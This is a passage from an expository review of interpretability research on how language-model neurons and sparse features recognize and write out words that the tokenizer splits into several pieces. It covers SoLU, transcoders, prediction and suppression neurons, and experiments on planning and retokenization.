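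A strong single-neuron feature changes this result. If another neuron enters SoLU with a value of 5, the 20 neurons differ from the inactive ones by only 0.04 after LayerNorm, compared with 2.5 without that neuron. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models had two tiers of features: some on single neurons, which dominate when present, and others across many neurons, which matter mainly when the first kind is absent.

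One author checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit that pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the authors thought the effect was too striking to be an illusion. The SoLU models may therefore have represented many words across groups of neurons, in addition to the few words that had visible neurons of their own.

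### Learning features from combinations of neurons

If features are combinations of neurons, researchers can try to learn the combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of learned features. Training penalizes it for using many features, so only a few are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues applied one to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model and obtained more than 4,000 features. A human evaluator rated the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

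A transcoder has nearly the same design but a different target. It takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), output = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is one feature's activation. A transcoder is more useful than a sparse autoencoder for studying how a model recognizes words, because it gives a simplified account of what the MLP does rather than showing what a vector contains. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, compared 50 random features of each kind without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

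These methods give only partial evidence about multi-token words in early layers. Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2's first MLP layer that responds to "owsky", "kowski", "chenko" and similar endings of Eastern European surnames. They identified the feature from the direct effect of each token by itself, so their result shows that the layer groups related word pieces, but not that it combines them with the earlier pieces of a name.

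*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports autoencoder features that respond to particular n-grams. Features for single tokens were most common in early layers and features for bigrams in later ones. The paper's explanation is that attention has gathered information from earlier tokens by the later layers. This pattern may still fit with the idea that early layers merge tokens, because which layers count as "early" depends on the model. The paper's models included GPT-2, and the larger GPT-2 models don't assemble even two-token words until layer 7.

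### Are neurons good enough after all?

Several papers from 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons that could explain how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". About 200 were enough. Holding all other MLP neurons at their average activations left the model's preference for the correct verb almost unchanged, while holding those 200 at their averages almost eliminated it. Sparse autoencoders needed about as many features. Earlier comparisons had favored autoencoders partly because they tested the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons, which made the sets about 100 times larger.

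This result does not show that each neuron has one meaning. The test used four simple sentence patterns, and a neuron can be essential to those sentences while also responding to hundreds of things absent from them. The "prime factors" neuron could belong to a small circuit for mathematical text and still fire for "International Coven". When Arora and colleagues traced how the model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, one of the neurons that promote "Austin" had the automatically generated description "words ending in 'un'". Three neurons were also enough to isolate "social security", so a small set of neurons is compatible with superposition.

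*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". It also extends the compound-word test, which checks whether a feature separates a phrase from near misses, to 1,500 phrases. A second measure counts how many of the feature's ten strongest activations contain the phrase. The "prime factors" neuron would score high on the first measure and low on the second.

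Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, also redesigned the MLP, replacing each layer's MLP with a large pool of neurons that have no activation function. A gating network selects a few neurons for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs. A linear neuron cannot detect "Trending" by itself, so the selection step has to supply the nonlinearity. SoLU without LayerNorm hurt performance, but this design was competitive with standard layers that used the same amount of compute. Adding an activation function to the neurons made predictions worse.

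Schug trained a four-layer model on simple children's stories to see whether the design was easier to interpret. The model selected similar sets of neurons for related words, such as the names of characters, or "is" and "was". Schug analyzed these sets and not the individual neurons, which could still help process many unrelated words.

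## Do late layers turn concepts back into word pieces?

Some neurons near the output raise the score of one particular next token, and a few of them seem to help finish words that the tokenizer has split. It is much less clear that they do this by converting the model's internal representation of a whole word into the word's pieces. No published experiment appears to have tested that directly, and the indirect evidence has other possible explanations.

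### The "stragglers" and "nappies" neurons

If the tokenizer splits "stragglers" into st|rag|glers, a model needs three steps to write it. It chooses "st", takes that token as input, chooses "rag", and does the same for "glers". Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of a SoLU model that acts at the second step by firing on "st" and raising the logit of "rag". Another late neuron fires on "n" and raises the logit of "app", which helps the model write n|app|ies.

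They interpret each of these neurons as an extra item in the model's output vocabulary. The matrix that produces the logits has a row for every token but none for "stragglers", so the model cannot score the whole word. The neuron would make up for the missing row by responding to the model's representation of "stragglers" and raising the logit of the next piece. It would do this only after "st", since "rag" is the wrong output anywhere else.

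On this reading, the neuron, like the "Trending" neuron, has to combine two conditions: the word to write is "stragglers", and the current token is "st". If it depended only on the word, it would promote "rag" too early, and if it depended only on the token, it would promote "rag" after the "st" of any word. The published examples show that the neuron fires on "st", but not that it depends on the word. The main reason to think it does is that it is in a late layer, where the model should already have computed which word to write.

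Elhage and colleagues also noticed an apparent duality between early-layer features that recognize multi-token words and late-layer features that write them out, but they had not investigated it in detail. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* speculates that the second half of a model mirrors the first, partly because interfering with either the first or the last layer can be very damaging. This damage is weak evidence for retokenization, because a layer can be essential for many reasons. The damage also varies between models. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in Pythia models, but GPT-2 models kept most of their predictions.

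### Reading a neuron's effect on the next token

The calculation that Elhage and colleagues used to check the base64 neuron also works for late neurons. If W_U is the unembedding matrix, which produces the logits, then for a neuron with activation a and output vector w_out:

change in logits = a · W_U w_out

Suppose the entry for "rag" in W_U w_out is 1.2 and the neuron's activation is 3. The neuron then adds 3.6 to the logit of "rag". If the other logits stay the same, this multiplies the token's odds by about 37, so a probability of 1% would become 27%.

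This calculation can also show that a neuron does more than it first appears to. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. As expected, these neurons raised the scores of most capitalized tokens and lowered the scores of most lowercase ones. But they also raised the scores of "amazon" and "wordpress", so they probably help the model write web addresses too.

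A last-layer neuron in a deep model is nearly as easy to interpret as the base64 neuron in the one-layer model, since no later layer can use or cancel its output. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) studies rare-token neurons in the last layer because that layer feeds directly into the unembedding matrix. A middle-layer neuron is harder to interpret because it also affects the model's predictions through later layers.

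Even a last-layer neuron can affect the output through the final LayerNorm. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) describe a last-layer neuron with a large output vector and almost no direct effect on the logits. When they increased its activation, the residual stream grew and LayerNorm divided it by a larger number, which moved all the logits closer together. The ranking of the tokens hardly changed, but their probabilities became more even.

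Many newer models, including Llama and OLMo, add a further complication. Their neurons multiply two factors, and add

Swish(w_gate · r) × (w_in · r) × w_out

to the residual stream, where r is the normalized residual stream and Swish is a smooth version of ReLU that dips slightly below zero. If the two factors have opposite signs, the neuron lowers the tokens that its output vector appears to promote. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, examined a last-layer neuron in OLMo-7B whose output vector matches "again". About 68% of the time, its signs were such that it lowered "again", and the strongest cases usually came before other adverbs, such as "instead" or "later". When both factors were negative, which happened 17% of the time, the neuron raised "again", and in the strongest cases "again" was often the right next word, as after "once".

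### Spelling a word out or continuing it

Even a correct reading of the output weights does not show why a neuron fired. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this in their 2023 paper on compound words with the prompt "A famous landmark in Paris is". To answer "Eiffel Tower", the model has to write four tokens: "E", "iff", "el" and " Tower". Suppose a late neuron promotes "el" after "iff". The neuron may be helping to spell out "Eiffel Tower", which the model had already selected at the word "is". Or the model may have identified the name only after writing "E" and "iff", and the neuron is continuing a familiar n-gram. The OPT neuron that detects "weather" and promotes "patterns" does something similar in an early layer, and there is no sign that the model is spelling out a chosen phrase there.

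A researcher could separate the two explanations by keeping the written pieces fixed and changing which word the context calls for. Suppose a tokenizer splits "stoats" into st|oats, and compare two unfinished sentences:

- The guide waited for the slowest walkers and the st
- The gamekeeper trapped the weasels and the st

A neuron that only continues from the last few tokens should fire equally in both. One that spells out "stragglers" should fire only in the first, and setting its activation to zero there should make "rag" less likely. The test needs a point where several words are still possible, so it would not work after E|iff, where "el" follows in almost any context.

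A difference in firing would still not be conclusive, since the neuron might be responding to the topic of walking rather than the word "stragglers". A stronger test would use activation patching to copy the suspected representation of "stragglers" into the sentence about weasels, then check whether the neuron fires and the model writes "rag". Busigin and Pinter ran patching experiments on the early process in twelve models, but there seem to be no equivalent experiments on late neurons and multi-token words.

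Researchers could also trace where the "rag" neuron gets its information. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this for "next-token neurons", whose output weights match the embedding of one token. If an attention head's output has a large dot product with such a neuron's input weights, the head helps activate it. The paper then compares prompts in which a head does and does not activate a particular neuron, such as the "go" neuron. The same method could show whether the heads that activate the "rag" neuron bring information only from nearby tokens or also from the rest of the sentence.

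### Is the whole word available before its pieces?

Llama 2-7B can often write out a multi-token word from a single internal vector, so it has some way of turning a represented word into tokens. In the experiment that showed this, however, the researchers supplied the vector and asked the model to repeat the word. For retokenization to happen in ordinary writing, the model must itself represent the word before writing it.

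Kaplan and colleagues found some evidence that it does when they added multi-token words to Llama 2-7B's vocabulary. For each word, they took the vector from the earliest layer at which the model could reproduce the word. They converted this vector into a new input embedding and a new row of the unembedding matrix, using maps fitted to the existing vocabulary. They then trained two matrices to adjust the new entries, for up to 30 minutes on a single GPU, and kept the original weights frozen. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was right when the next word was an added word.

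| Top prediction | WikiText | PubMed abstracts | Arabic Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| New whole-word token | 17.1% | 18.0% | 40.2% |
| New whole-word token, with entries built by averaging the pieces' embeddings | 7.1% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| New whole-word token or original first piece | 28.4% | 25.9% | 41.4% |
| Original first piece, in the unmodified model | 32.2% | 28.0% | 41.3% |

The entries in the second row went through the same procedure but started from averages of the pieces' embeddings, and they worked much less well. The model's final vector therefore seems to contain information about the whole word before the model has written any of it, in a form related to the vector the model builds when reading the word. In Arabic, the expanded model chose the whole word almost as often as the original model chose the right first piece. This result may look especially strong partly because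 the researchers added only Arabic words that appeared at least 50 times in the test text, compared with at least once for WikiText, and common words are easier to predict.

The training may also have created part of the connection between the final vector and the new words. The expanded model writes each added word in one step, so it no longer has to write the word in pieces. The experiment supports the idea that there is a whole word to convert into pieces, but it doesn't identify any neuron that converts it.

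Research on planning gives more direct evidence that models can choose a word early. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that some models have features for a coming word, such as "accountant", that cause them to write "an" instead of "a" before it. Removing these features changed the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming poetry, features for possible rhyme words became active before the model began the line. Replacing those features with others changed how the line ended.

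A model can contain information about a coming word without using it. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied rhyming couplets in three model families at more than ten sizes. Simple probes could identify the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B used this information. The whole words in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment could likewise be represented but unused.

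These studies do not follow a planned word as the model writes its pieces, and some of their methods would miss a word that has no token of its own. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a feature as planning only if its output weights favor a particular future token and suppressing it either changes what the model writes before that token or removes the token from the output. No feature's output weights can favor "stragglers" as a whole, because the word has no row in the unembedding matrix. But researchers could apply the definition to the word's pieces by looking for a feature that favors "rag" before the model has written "st", and testing whether suppressing it makes the model choose something other than "st".

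### Prediction and suppression neurons

Late neurons do help to choose tokens. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* describes a neuron in GPT-2 Large that is crucial for predicting " an" and whose weights match that token's embedding. In a comparison between a prompt that called for "an apple" and one that called for "a lemon", patching this neuron alone accounted for about half the difference. The neuron converts information about an upcoming word into a specific token, much as a retokenization neuron would, but "an" is a separate word, not a piece of "apple".

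Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues looked for neurons of this general kind throughout GPT-2 by calculating W_U w_out for each neuron. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a small set of related tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged, while a suppression neuron lowers them for such a set. One prediction neuron does this for the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. In five models trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common past the halfway point of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers.

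*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* bases its last two stages on this pattern. In prediction ensembling, many components together turn the model's features into candidates for the next token. In residual sharpening, the last layers remove features no longer useful and adjust the model's confidence. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the models, and the models' intermediate predictions moved closer to the final ones as these neurons became more common.

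The "rag" neuron would fit into the third stage, but so would a neuron for calendar years. Every prediction has to end as a token, even when the word is a single token, so the stages could exist without any special process for spelling. The paper also averages over many tokens and warns that this may hide what happens with particular kinds of token, which could include those in the middle of a word.

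Some of these neurons affect word pieces without representing any particular word. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found one that raises the scores of tokens beginning with a space and lowers the scores of the rest. In English, a token without a leading space often continues the current word, so this neuron influences whether the model continues a word or starts a new one. They also found that suppression neurons, which lower the scores of certain tokens, fire far more often when the next token is one of those tokens. A neuron that reliably fires just before "rag" could therefore be lowering that token's score.

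Causal tests have so far been too broad to settle the matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) ablated neurons that behave alike in separately trained models. Ablating them changed the models' predictions much more than ablating the other neurons did, and early-layer neurons appeared to matter most, but the test did not separately measure the effect on words split into several tokens. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) identified neurons involved in spelling a token letter by letter and found more of them for the first letter than for the third, but this task differs from writing a word in its usual tokens.

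*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* contains the closest study of word pieces, a test on the ending "ing". The researchers collected passages in which the next token was or was not "ing" and trained probes on 32 prediction and suppression neurons at the token before. Groups of neurons predicted "ing" better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model itself. As with compound words in early layers, the information seems to be spread over several neurons. But the probes show only that these neurons carry the information, and the passages differed in their context and the pieces already written. A neuron could predict "ing" because it often follows "walk", or because the grammar calls for it, without representing "walking".
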